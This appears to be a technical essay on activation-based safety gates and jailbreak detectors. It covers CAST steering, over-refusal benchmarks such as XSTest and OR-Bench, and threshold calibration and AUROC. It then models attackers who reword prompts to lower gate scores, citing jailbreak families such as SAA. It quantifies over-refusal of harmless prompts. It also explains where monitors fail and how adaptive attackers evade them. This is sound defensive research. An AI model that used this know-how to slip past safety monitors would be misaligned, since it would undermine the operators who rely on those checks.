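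Röttger and colleagues sorted each response by hand into full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. Any direct attempt at an answer counts as full compliance, however inaccurate. A response that only suggests an alternative, such as decorating a piñata instead of smashing it, counts as full refusal. Partial refusals include responses that first decline and then answer anyway. Llama 2, with the system prompt that Meta originally supplied, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused 21.6%, so its over-refusal rate was 38% or about 60%, depending on whether partial refusals count. It fully refused 24 out of 25 questions set in safe contexts such as video games. Röttger and colleagues attributed such errors to "lexical overfitting", or excessive sensitivity to particular words. These results are from 2023, but a condition vector can also be too sensitive to particular words.

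OR-Bench, released in 2024, is another benchmark for over-refusal. In *AdaSteer*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe its prompts as ones that count as safe but that models are likely to reject. A model should answer all of them, so the natural score is the share it refuses. Bosco and Srinivasan used the benchmark's harder subset, OR-Bench-hard, to test their gated Falcon-Mamba.

The original CAST test used everyday Alpaca instructions as its harmless prompts, so a gate can let nearly all of them through even if its score responds to little more than subject and vocabulary. Two tests of CAST on Llama 3.1 8B show how much the choice of harmless prompts can matter. Kasliwal and colleagues used Lee and colleagues' own data, and their model with the crime gate refused 81.8% of harmful prompts and 1.8% of harmless ones. Canesse and colleagues used harmless prompts that shared either key words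 or sentence structure with harmful ones, and their gated model refused 81.5% of harmful prompts but 29.2% of harmless ones. The two teams built their gates from different harmful prompts and judged refusals differently, so the harmless prompts may not explain the entire gap. Still, a gate that refuses very few everyday instructions can refuse many sensitive but harmless ones.

### CAST against other steering methods

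*AdaSteer* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) and *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compare CAST with other methods on XSTest, using the same three models. Each paper proposes a method that adapts the steering to the prompt. Each also tests Surgical, an earlier method that extracts a vector for false refusals, removes the part that reflects genuine refusals, and steers every prompt with what remains. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that got full compliance, as judged by GPT-4o in both papers. The figures from Zhao and colleagues are averages over XSTest and OKTest, a suite of 300 safe questions containing harmful or sensitive words.

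| Steering | Sheng: Llama 3.1 8B | Sheng: Qwen 2.5 7B | Sheng: Gemma 2 9B | Zhao: Llama 3.1 8B | Zhao: Qwen 2.5 7B | Zhao: Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 | 97.2 | 82.0 | 94.4 | 95.0 | 86.3 |
| CAST | 90.0 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 95.0 | 95.6 | 82.0 |
| Surgical | 62.0 | 72.0 | 87.6 | 82.4 | 95.3 | 90.5 |
| AlphaSteer | 91.2 | 95.6 | 79.2 | – | – | – |
| AdaSteer | – | – | – | 97.9 | 91.1 | 92.8 |
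| Refusal vector on every prompt | 4.0 | 71.6 | 6.0 | – | – | – |

The XSTest and OKTest columns in Zhao and colleagues' separate results for each suite are probably swapped, though this doesn't affect the averages. They list CAST's compliance on XSTest as 96.0%, 96.0% and 80.7%, against 96.0%, 94.0% and 89.3% without steering. But 80.7% and 89.3% are impossible with XSTest's 250 prompts, while they match 242 and 268 of OKTest's 300. If the columns are swapped, CAST's compliance on XSTest is 94.0%, 95.2% and 83.2%.

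In these figures, CAST reduces compliance with sensitive but harmless requests only slightly, by at most 5.6 points, and not at all on Llama and Qwen in Zhao and colleagues' test. Some differences between methods are also tiny. On Llama, AlphaSteer complies with three more of the 250 XSTest prompts than CAST does.

The comparisons are weaker evidence of what CAST could do with a well-chosen threshold. Neither team gives a threshold for CAST or mentions retuning it when describing its set-up. The two teams also seem to have run CAST at different operating points. Sheng and colleagues found that three models with CAST refused, on average, 80.6%, 67.3% and 73.0% of harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the same models with CAST refused only 63.4%, 42.0% and 34.1%, although six of the seven kinds of disguise were the same. The version that refused more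 harmful prompts also lost more compliance on harmless ones. A lower threshold would explain this, but so could differences in the refusal vector or its strength.

Sheng and colleagues' version of CAST had a much bigger problem with mathematics. All three models scored zero on two sets of maths problems, although they had scored 79% to 96% on one of those sets without steering. Sheng and colleagues think the gate classified the problems as malicious. A maths problem resembles neither a harmful request nor a typical Alpaca instruction, so its score on a direction that separates those two groups could fall on either side of the threshold. AlphaSteer had an advantage because its harmless training data included 900 maths problems. A gate can evidently do well on XSTest and still be unusable, so a developer needs to check ordinary tasks as well as sensitive ones.

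Canesse and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison. They tuned all the methods on a shared validation set that included sensitive harmless prompts, and chose CAST's layer, threshold and direction by the best F1. For each of 50 harmful prompts that a model had answered, a language model wrote ten harmless neighbours, five with the same structure and five with the same harmful words. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless neighbours not refused:

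| Model | No steering | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer | Refusal vector on every prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 92.5 / 94.2 | 95.6 / 66.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 89.9 / 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 88.4 / 47.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 65.8 / 94.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 |

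AlphaSteer beat CAST on both measures on all four models. The unsteered models refused almost none of the harmless neighbours, so nearly all the refusals under CAST must come from the gate. On Llama, the gate fired on at least 26% of these prompts, yet the model's score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell by only 0.07 points. AlphaSteer's advantage on sensitive prompts came with a larger drop in MMLU score, between 2.5 and 10.3 points. AlphaSteer also had more varied harmless training data than CAST, which used only Alpaca instructions as harmless examples when learning its condition vector. On the much larger Llama 4 Scout, CAST preserved more harmless answers (94.6% against 74.8%) but refused far fewer harmful prompts (44.6% against 79.7%).

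CAST's results also depended on which model wrote the harmless prompts. When GPT-4o wrote them instead of Mistral Large, the share CAST let through fell from 70.8% to 60.6% on Llama and from 76.8% to 66.4% on Gemma, while AlphaSteer's average over the four models barely changed. Canesse and colleagues call the differences between the two generators marginal. That is true of the ranking of methods, but CAST's false-alarm rate rose by about 10 percentage points on both Llama and Gemma.

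### Hard negatives

The usual remedy is to add *hard negatives*, which are harmless prompts chosen because they look harmful. Developers can put them in the calibration set, where they affect the threshold, or in the training set, where they affect the score itself.

Adding hard negatives (sensitive but harmless prompts) to the calibration set changes the threshold, which moves the gate along its existing ROC curve. In the invented example, a developer who aims for 1% false alarms but calibrates only on the non-sensitive 97% of harmless prompts would set the threshold at 1.94. In use, the gate would then fire on 2.6% of all harmless prompts and 55% of the sensitive ones. Including sensitive prompts in their true proportion would raise the threshold to 2.33 and restore the 1% rate, but detection would drop from 86% to 75%.

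Limiting false alarms within the sensitive group itself means missing many more harmful prompts. A 5% limit requires a threshold of 2.82, at which the gate catches 57% of harmful prompts. A 1% limit requires 3.16, at which it catches only 44%. A calibration set with many hard negatives also raises the threshold, because the quantile rule sets it as if they were equally common in traffic. It is safer to keep the sensitive prompts in a separate list, report their false-positive rate separately, and decide how many more missed harmful prompts to accept for a lower rate.

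Including hard negatives (harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones) in the calibration set doesn't guarantee a high threshold. Canesse and colleagues included them, and CAST still refused between 8.6% and 29.2% of such prompts. Their test set had two harmful prompts for every harmless one. If the validation set had a similar mix, choosing the threshold with the best F1 score would have favoured a low one, because harmful prompts would have outnumbered harmless ones.

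Training on hard negatives can improve the ROC curve. If the harmless examples include nurses' questions about overdoses, a score that rises with every mention of an overdose no longer separates the training data well, so fitting has to favor features more closely related to the request's purpose. This works only if the activations at the chosen layer contain usable information about purpose. Otherwise, fitting can lower the scores of sensitive harmless requests only by giving less weight to features they share with harmful requests, which lowers the scores of harmful requests too.

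AdaSteer provides some indirect evidence on this tradeoff. Zhao and colleagues used OR-Bench prompts as harmless examples to find a direction related to harmfulness, and used wrongly refused OR-Bench prompts to fit a component that pushes the model back towards answering. When they removed that component, average compliance on XSTest and OKTest fell from 97.8% to 74.4% on Llama, from 91.1% to 79.6% on Qwen and from 92.8% to 90.2% on Gemma. Refusals of disguised harmful prompts stayed about the same on Llama but rose by 1.2 points on Qwen and 6.3 on Gemma. The component therefore raised compliance on Llama with little change in protection, but on Gemma it reduced protection by more than it raised compliance. Because the experiment removed the whole steering component, it doesn't isolate the effect of the hard negatives.

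A benchmark that supplies hard negatives for training can no longer serve as an independent test. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by training on OR-Bench and testing on XSTest and OKTest. A high score on familiar kinds of sensitive prompts may not carry over to new kinds, as Bosco and Srinivasan found when they held out XSTest's hardest category.

### Who decides what is harmless

All these rates are accurate only if the prompts are labelled correctly. Many XSTest labels leave little to dispute, such as the safe label for a question about killing weeds. Even so, Röttger and colleagues say only that models should refuse the unsafe prompts "for most applications", which leaves room for exceptions. Their labels for questions about fictional characters' private details are also open to some dispute. The 2023 version of GPT-4 fully refused 52% of these questions. Röttger and colleagues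 count those refusals as errors because no real person's privacy is at stake, but a deployer who wanted a simple rule against giving out personal identifiers might accept these refusals.

There is more serious disagreement about whether models should refuse medical and legal questions. Kasliwal and colleagues list unqualified legal or medical advice, along with help with crime, as content that a deployed model should refuse. The worry is that someone will rely on bad advice, which is a different kind of harm from helping a criminal. They also call health and legal topics grey areas, and tolerate more over-refusal there. The models they tested mostly answered such questions. Unsteered Llama 3.1 8B refused 42.2% of the harmful crime prompts but only 4.4% of the legal prompts that the dataset marks for refusal. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 34.8% and 1.0%. It is more plausible that Meta and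 Google didn't think most of these questions should be refused than that safety training failed almost completely on legal advice.

Suppose a tenant asks whether a landlord may keep the deposit, and the gate fires. This could be correct under Kasliwal and colleagues' policy, but a legal-aid charity would call it a false alarm. The activations, score and threshold are identical in both cases. Better training cannot resolve the disagreement, because the two policies require different responses to the same prompt.

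Agreement between annotators can show that prompts are harmless only if the annotators were judging harmlessness. For XSTest, annotators agreed on 93.8% to 98.4% of responses, depending on the model, but they were classifying the responses as compliance or refusal. Canesse and colleagues also had people check refusal labels. They checked only about 50 sets of generated prompts by hand before finalising the instructions, so they relied largely on the language model that wrote the neighbours to make them harmless.

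When harm is rare, disputed labels distort the detection rate far more than the false-positive rate. Suppose, in the invented example, a stricter policy marks a random tenth of the sensitive requests for refusal. This relabels 2,997 harmless prompts as harmful, raising the number of harmful prompts from 1,000 to 3,997. With the threshold still at 2.33, the gate fires on the same prompts as before, and its false-positive rate barely changes, from 1.00% to 0.93%. But it catches about 1,520 of the 3,997 harmful prompts, so its detection rate falls from 75% to 38%.

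## Why thresholds and ROC curves from fixed data do not carry over

A gate's error rate depends on the prompts used to measure it. A threshold that gave 1% false alarms on one set of prompts may give 10% on another, even if no attacker is working against the gate. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this effect can be. The study tested four detectors that use a model's internal computation, and one that uses only the text, on four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters each (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna). The harmful prompts came from twelve published families of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. The threat model assumes an attacker who submits published prompts, has no access to the detector and does not optimise against it.

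### From detectors to gates

These detectors only flag prompts and don't steer the model. But a gate decides whether to fire in the same way, by computing a score from the model's internal values and comparing it with a threshold. In Bosco and Srinivasan's system, for example, the model runs unmodified unless the detector fires, so any error the detector makes is also an error of the gate.

Two of the detectors closely resemble the scores that gates use. HiddenDetect computes the cosine similarity between a prompt's hidden states and a refusal vector. The gate in the steering method *REINS* (2026) also uses a cosine similarity, but with a pattern extracted from harmful prompts. Its threshold catches as many harmful prompts as possible while keeping firings on harmless ones within a fixed limit. Tehabsim and colleagues also trained a linear probe, the kind of detector that triggers Bosco and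 Srinivasan's steering.

The other two internal detectors are GradSafe and MTK. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients (the changes training on the prompt would make to the model's weights) with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces MTK. At each layer, MTK sorts 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmless, by their distance from the new prompt and records how high the nearest harmless ones rank. An anomaly detector trained on harmless prompts then scores the sequence of ranks. The text-only baseline, windowed perplexity, measures how improbable the wording is.

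The comparison with gates is limited because Tehabsim and colleagues didn't test CAST's own condition score. They also interpret their detection rates as attack prompts caught rather than harmful answers prevented, so their results are more direct evidence of how often a gate would fire than of what users would see.

### Thresholds on real traffic

Tehabsim and colleagues set their thresholds by the benign quantile rule. They first took 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and chose the threshold that 5% of them exceeded. Then they applied it to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which consists of prompts that real users gave a chatbot. The table shows the percentage of those 500 prompts that each detector flagged:

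| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6 | 11.6 | 27.2 | 25.2 |
| Linear probe | 19.8 | 12.4 | 16.6 | 16.4 |
| GradSafe | 7.8 | 11.0 | 30.4 | 26.0 |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 17.4 |

MTK's false-positive rate was between 2.3 and 5.4 times the intended 5%. Only HiddenDetect on Mistral stayed at or below 5%, and at that threshold it detected an average of 3.7% of attacks.

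Sampling error explains little of this. With 200 calibration prompts, chance could plausibly raise the measured rate to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 rates are higher. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly set, its false-positive rate was lower than with the Dolly threshold. The source of the calibration prompts therefore mattered more than their number. On WildChat, a second collection of real conversations, the Dolly thresholds produced false-positive rates above the 5% budget in 19 of 20 cases. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though imperfectly.

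Part of the cause for MTK and the linear probe is that Dolly supplied 300 of the 800 harmless prompts they use as reference or training data. Other Dolly prompts score lower than real users' prompts do, so a threshold that 5% of Dolly prompts exceed is too low for real traffic. CAST could have the same problem. All its harmless prompts came from Alpaca, so its low refusal rates on them may not hold for real users.

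Doing well on sensitive requests doesn't rule out this failure. Zhang and colleagues set MTK's threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on Dolly, and on Llama 2 it flagged only 2% of prompts from OR-Bench, the over-refusal benchmark. But OR-Bench also supplied a quarter of MTK's harmless reference prompts. In Tehabsim and colleagues' test on the same model, MTK flagged 23.6% of the ToxicChat prompts. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that the false-positive rate of HSF, a small classifier that uses hidden states, rose from 5% on Dolly to 32% on OR-Bench.

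In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested how much a probe's performance depends on the datasets used to train it. Fomin trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations, using a benchmark of 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of attacks, harmful requests and ordinary text. The AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. It fell to 0.912 when each dataset was left out of training in turn and used only for testing. At the default threshold of 0.5, the probe flagged 0.4% of Dolly prompts but 17.4% of ordinary emails from the Enron collection. The probe caught 90.8% of the requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench, although both datasets consist of direct harmful requests.

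The threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on another. The share of malicious prompts explains some of this range. In one of the two datasets at 0.01, 95% of the prompts were malicious, which favours a low threshold. But only 37% were malicious in the other, so the scores must also have been distributed differently across datasets.

Fomin's explanation is that probes partly learn to recognise datasets. A simple classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the activations with 89.1% accuracy. Since many datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, recognising the source often gives the right label. Fomin tried removing the 16 directions that best identified the datasets, but accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, which suggests that information about the source overlaps with information about harm. The best of seven standard remedies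 gained only 0.7 points.

A threshold can fail even when new prompts ask for the same kinds of task. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested a guardrail that flags an AI agent's reply if its wording is too close to the records the agent retrieved. This guardrail uses text rather than activations, but its threshold is set in the same way. Xiao calibrated one threshold for each of two language models on 192 legitimate replies, and neither threshold gave any false alarms on those replies. On 192 replies to differently worded requests for the same four tasks, the thresholds gave 15 false alarms (7.8%) for one model and 69 (35.9%) for the other.

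Zero false alarms in 192 would put the true rate below about 1.6% with 95% confidence (see the section on sampling error), but only if the prompts were independent and came from the same source as the traffic. Xiao's calibration replies came from only 24 request templates, and the test used 24 new ones.

*REACT* (2026), which steers a model's reasoning as well as its answers, uses a gate whose threshold was set on English prompts. It similarly warns that a change of subject, language, dialect or user population could alter how often the gate fires, and advises deployers to recalibrate and monitor it on harmless traffic from their own setting.

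### What recalibration costs

Tehabsim and colleagues brought false alarms under control by recalibrating. With thresholds set on ToxicChat prompts, MTK's false-positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts was between 3.2% and 5.4%. But the thresholds had to rise, so the detectors caught fewer attacks. The linear probe's average detection rate over the twelve families fell from 95.4% to 70.5% on Llama 2 and from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna.

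In a small family of 42 prompts, MTK caught 39 with the Dolly threshold on Llama 2, close to the 95% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for this kind of attack. But that threshold also flagged almost a quarter of real users' harmless prompts. With the ToxicChat threshold, MTK caught 18 of the 42.

A false-positive rate of 5% is still high for a service where nearly all traffic is harmless, so Tehabsim and colleagues also tested a 1% budget. Each cell below gives the average AUROC, then the average percentage of attacks detected with thresholds set for 5% and 1% false positives on real users' prompts:

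| Model | MTK | Linear probe | GradSafe | HiddenDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.935 / 57.0 / 12.5 | 0.950 / 70.5 / 36.3 | 0.937 / 69.7 / 22.0 | 0.893 / 48.8 / 7.9 |
| Llama 3 | 0.962 / 74.2 / 17.4 | 0.938 / 68.3 / 41.6 | 0.947 / 64.6 / 20.0 | 0.591 / 8.5 / 1.2 |
| Mistral | 0.943 / 60.8 / 16.0 | 0.881 / 50.6 / 28.6 | 0.786 / 35.0 / 17.8 | 0.626 / 9.4 / 0.8 |
| Vicuna | 0.912 / 55.4 / 36.9 | 0.889 / 40.3 / 18.8 | 0.806 / 41.0 / 21.3 | 0.930 / 52.9 / 26.8 |

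At the 1% budget, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. The detector with the highest AUROC, MTK on Llama 3 at 0.962, caught only 17.4%. On Llama 2, windowed perplexity had an AUROC of 0.574, not far above chance, but caught 17.1% of attacks at the same budget, compared with 12.5% for MTK. It caught every prompt in one attack family and missed most of the other families.

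These figures do not reliably rank the detectors. Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt HiddenDetect for all four models and GradSafe for three. The averages also give every family equal weight, although the smallest has 19 prompts and the largest have 500.

### How a high AUROC can go with low detection

The AUROC has a second reading that explains these results. For each attack prompt, take the share of harmless prompts that score higher. Averaged over all attacks, this share is one minus the AUROC. If the $n$ attacks have scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, then, leaving ties aside,

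$$1 - \text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{FPR}(s_i),$$

where $\mathrm{FPR}(s_i)$ is the false-positive rate the detector would have with its threshold at $s_i$.

For MTK on Llama 2, the AUROC is 0.942 on the family of attacks that Tehabsim and colleagues label SAA, so on average only 5.8% of harmless prompts score higher than an SAA prompt. That is a good ranking, but a 5% false-positive budget puts the threshold at the score that only 5% of harmless prompts exceed, so an attack that 5.8% of them outscore falls just under it.

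The scores of the SAA prompts are also close together, so they cross the threshold almost all at once. At a measured false-positive rate of 5.4% (27 of 500 harmless prompts), MTK caught 11.4% of the SAA prompts (57 of 500). Allowing 11 more false alarms, for a rate of 7.6%, would have raised detection to all 500. If harmful and harmless scores were both normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.942 would mean about 73% detection at 5.4% false positives, compared with the measured 11.4%.

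The clustering may occur because all the published SAA prompts share one underlying request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built a version with 850 different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of these on Llama 2 and 0.7% on Llama 3, so the low detection wasn't specific to the original request. Removing the suffix, a string that the attack appends to each prompt, raised detection to 93.5% on Llama 2 and 96.9% on Llama 3, but only from 1.8% to 6.7% on Vicuna.

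With 1,000 calibration prompts and a 5% target, the true false-positive rate typically differs from the target by about 0.7 percentage points. That difference would barely affect harmless users, but because the curve is so steep, it could noticeably change how much of the SAA family the detector catches.

The AUROC does guarantee some detection, but very little at the thresholds a deployer would use. Every missed attack has a score at or below the threshold, so it contributes at least the false-positive rate $\alpha$ to the sum above. The share of missed attacks therefore can't exceed $(1-\text{AUROC})/\alpha$, which gives

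$$d_\alpha \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\text{AUROC}}{\alpha},$$

where $d_\alpha$ is the detection rate at a false-positive rate of $\alpha$. At 1% false positives, the guarantee is zero unless the AUROC exceeds 0.99. An AUROC of 0.962 guarantees nothing until the false-positive rate exceeds 3.8%. In the invented example of the earlier sections, an AUROC of 0.98 went with 75% detection at 1% false positives, but only because the scores followed two normal distributions. Scores with a different shape could have the same AUROC and no detection at that threshold.

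It is safer to report false-positive and detection rates obtained by applying a stated threshold to the scores. The published rates for the guardrail Xiao tested were interpolated between points on the ROC curve for every configuration. When Xiao applied the thresholds directly, the false-positive rate changed in 19 of the 21 configurations.

### Ranking failures and operating-point failures

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) evaluates a detector both by how well it ranks prompts and by the decisions it makes at a low false-positive rate. A detector can miss attacks through a *ranking failure*, in which harmful prompts score no higher than many harmless ones, or an *operating-point failure*, in which they outscore most harmless prompts but still score below the threshold.

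HiddenDetect ranks SAA attacks on Llama 3 below most harmless prompts. Its AUROC is 0.09, so the average attack scores below 91% of harmless prompts, and a threshold low enough to catch most of these attacks would flag nearly everything. MTK ranks SAA attacks on Llama 2 and Llama 3 well, with AUROCs of 0.942 and 0.918, but its threshold catches only 11.4% and 0.2% of them.

A new threshold can fix an operating-point failure but not a ranking failure, and even then it may produce too many false positives. For MTK on Llama 2, the new threshold would add about two percentage points of false positives. On Llama 3, the average SAA prompt scores lower than 8.2% of harmless prompts, so catching most of the family would probably require a false-positive rate of around 8%. A developer who can accept a rate of only 1% would need a better score.

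A threshold is easier to correct when it is stricter than the false-alarm budget requires. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) studied detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model processes. One detector was a language model asked whether its input contained an injection, with the probability of "yes" as its score. Biswas set its threshold for 1% false alarms on short, standalone prompts and then used it on documents, some with hidden instructions that would change the model's behaviour. The detector flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents and missed 80.5% of the attacks, although its AUROC was 0.909. Lowering the threshold until the detector flagged 1% of harmless documents should catch more attacks without exceeding the original budget, but the AUROC alone doesn't determine how many more.

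On the same documents, the text classifier ProtectAI-v2 flagged 39.7% of the harmless ones and missed 69.3% of the attacks. Its AUROC was 0.424, slightly worse than chance. A higher threshold would make the classifier miss more attacks, and a lower one would make it flag more harmless documents.

Changing the data behind a score can repair a ranking failure, but it can also make the detector miss other attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA, then reset the threshold to the 5% budget. On Llama 3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. Replacing the same reference prompts with ordinary malicious ones had almost no effect. On Mistral, the SAA-like prompts lowered detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the other families from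 47.2% to 9.5%.

Even a random choice of reference prompts can have a large effect. When Tehabsim and colleagues kept the test prompts fixed and redrew only the references, MTK's detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. The overall AUROC varied much less. They also ran MTK's released code with 50 random seeds. The seed that came with the code gave the second-highest average AUROC on Llama 2 and the highest on the other three models, so results from that seed alone would look better than typical. A gate's condition vector also depends on its training prompts, so its developers could check for the same sensitivity by rebuilding the vector from several samples of those prompts and comparing detection for each kind of attack.

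### Pooled and attack-only calibration error

A developer might instead check whether a detector's scores are accurate as probabilities. This is the other meaning of calibration, and the usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts prompts into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the share of its prompts that are attacks:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{average score}_b - \text{share of attacks}_b\,\bigr|$$

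Here $n_b$ is the number of prompts in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. An error of zero means the scores match the observed frequencies in every bin.

Biswas computed this error for the larger version of Prompt-Guard-2, a text classifier from Meta, on 60 documents with harmful hidden instructions and 778 harmless ones. The error was only 0.062 over all 838 documents, but it was 0.907 on the attacks alone, because the classifier gave them an average probability of 9.3% when the ideal was 100%.

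The pooled error is small because attacks make up only 7.2% of the test documents. Even if all of them scored zero, they could add at most 0.072 to the error. Biswas proves that $m$ confidently missed attacks among $N$ inputs add at most $m/N$. With ten times as many harmless documents, the limit would be 0.008. The pooled error is therefore least sensitive to missed attacks when nearly all traffic is harmless, as it is for most deployed gates.

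A detector that gave all 838 documents the same score of 0.072 would have a pooled error of about zero, but it couldn't tell an attack from a harmless document. Its error on attacks alone would be 0.928. A large attack-only error therefore doesn't prove that the probabilities are wrong, because an accurate probability is low when attacks are rare and hard to recognise.

How much the low scores matter depends on the threshold. With an average score of 0.093, at most 11 of the 60 attacks could reach the default threshold of 0.5. But Biswas set the threshold at 0.004, where the detector caught 47 of the 60 and flagged 14.5% of harmless documents. These rates can't be calculated from the figures 0.062 and 0.907. Biswas also found that the detectors gave missed attacks, on average, at least a 99% probability of being harmless. But the three classifiers' thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028,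 so that probability had to be above 97% for any attack they missed.

### The assumption behind every static ROC curve

A detection rate depends on which attacks are in the test set. If a share $w_k$ of harmful prompts comes from family $k$, the overall detection rate is

$$d(\theta) = \sum_k w_k\, d_k(\theta).$$

At the 5% budget on Llama 2, MTK caught 93.6% of prompts from the AutoDAN family and 11.4% from SAA. If harmful traffic were 90% AutoDAN and 10% SAA, MTK would catch 85.4% of it. If the proportions were reversed, it would catch 19.6%. The ROC curve would change even though the detector, the threshold and the prompts within each family stayed the same.

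A developer could correct for this by estimating the current mix of attacks and measuring the curve again. Every static ROC curve also rests on an assumption that better sampling can't correct. The curve uses

$$d(\theta) = \int_\theta^\infty p_1(s)\,ds,$$

where $p_1$ is the density of harmful scores, and $\theta$ appears only as the limit of the integral. In other words, harmful scores do not depend on where the threshold is. This is true of prompts stored in a file. A developer can try a thousand thresholds on them, and their scores won't change.

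When people write the prompts, the distribution of harmful scores can depend on the threshold $\theta$. The threshold determines which requests are refused, and someone who gets a refusal can reword the request and try again. The density then becomes $p_1(s;\theta)$, so a curve measured at one threshold may not predict the detection rate at another, even if the test prompts were a perfect sample of the traffic on the day of the test. Tehabsim and colleagues assumed an attacker who doesn't adapt, so the low detection rates they found did not depend on anyone responding to the detector.

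## How an attacker who responds to the gate changes its error rates

To predict a gate's error rates under attack, a developer needs to know how far attackers can move the condition scores of harmful prompts. That depends on what the attackers can see, how much effort they will put in, and how much they can change a request before it stops being worth making.

### What the attacker can see

Most attackers see only replies. A refusal doesn't tell them whether the gate fired or the model refused unaided, and an answer doesn't tell them how close the score came to the threshold. An attacker who can also see the condition score learns from every attempt whether a change of wording helped. With a copy of the model's weights, the condition vector and the threshold, an attacker can compute scores in private, and the operator may see nothing until a prompt arrives that is sure to pass. (This case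 matters for hosted services built on open models. Anyone who runs the model themselves can simply switch the gate off.)

Keeping the gate secret offers limited protection. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, warn that information about a classifier can leak and that outsiders can often infer it from the classifier's decisions. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, found efficient ways for attackers without perfect knowledge of a linear classifier to learn enough to attack it, and demonstrated them on spam data. Many condition scores are also linear in the activations, but the result doesn't carry over directly because a language model's users control words, not activations. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies people who have to estimate an unpublished classifier from the data they can get.

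### The score-lowering model

A simple model reduces all this to one number. The *score-lowering budget* $b$ is the largest amount by which an attacker can reduce a harmful prompt's condition score while keeping the request harmful. Better information and more effort both raise it. If every attacker has the same budget, a prompt with original score $s$ gets past the threshold $\theta$ whenever $s - b \le \theta$. The gate therefore catches only prompts that started more than $b$ above the threshold:

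$$d_b(\theta) = \Pr(s > \theta + b) = d(\theta + b)$$

Here $d$ is the detection rate when attackers don't respond to the gate. The false-positive rate stays at $\mathrm{FPR}(\theta)$, because harmless users aren't trying to get past the gate. Plotting $d_b(\theta)$ against $\mathrm{FPR}(\theta)$ for every threshold gives the *ROC curve under response*. Each point shows the gate's detection and false-positive rates after attackers have adjusted to that threshold.

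In the invented example, subtracting $b$ from every harmful score lowers the harmful mean from 3 to $3 - b$, which gives $d_b(\theta) = \Phi(3 - b - \theta)$. The table shows the detection rates:

| False-positive rate | Threshold | No response | $b = 0.5$ | $b = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 46% | 28% | 6% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 75% | 57% | 20% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 91% | 80% | 44% |
| 20% | 0.84 | 98% | 95% | 74% |

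When the attacker has a budget of 1.5, detection at the 1% threshold falls from 75% to 20%, and the AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.86. A budget of only 0.5 lowers the AUROC slightly, to 0.96, but lowers detection at the 1% threshold by 18 points. To get back to 75% detection against a budget of 1.5, the developer would have to lower the threshold to 0.83, where the gate fires on 20% of harmless prompts, including 99% of the sensitive ones.

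The attacker's budget and the false alarms on sensitive requests both arise because the score depends on subject and vocabulary. In the example, these account for two of the three points between harmful and harmless prompts. An attacker who could disguise both without changing the purpose would have a budget of two points, and the gate at 2.33 would catch 9% of such prompts. A score that depended more on purpose would reduce both the budget and the false alarms.

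### The recorded-attack illusion

An operator who measures the gate on logged attacks can get a very different impression. Suppose the threshold is 2.33, the budget is 1.5, and attackers make the smallest change that gets them through. Those who can't get through leave their prompts unchanged. About 25% of harmful prompts scored below the threshold from the start. Another 55% started between 2.33 and 3.83 and appear in the log just under 2.33. The gate catches the remaining 20%, which still score above the threshold.

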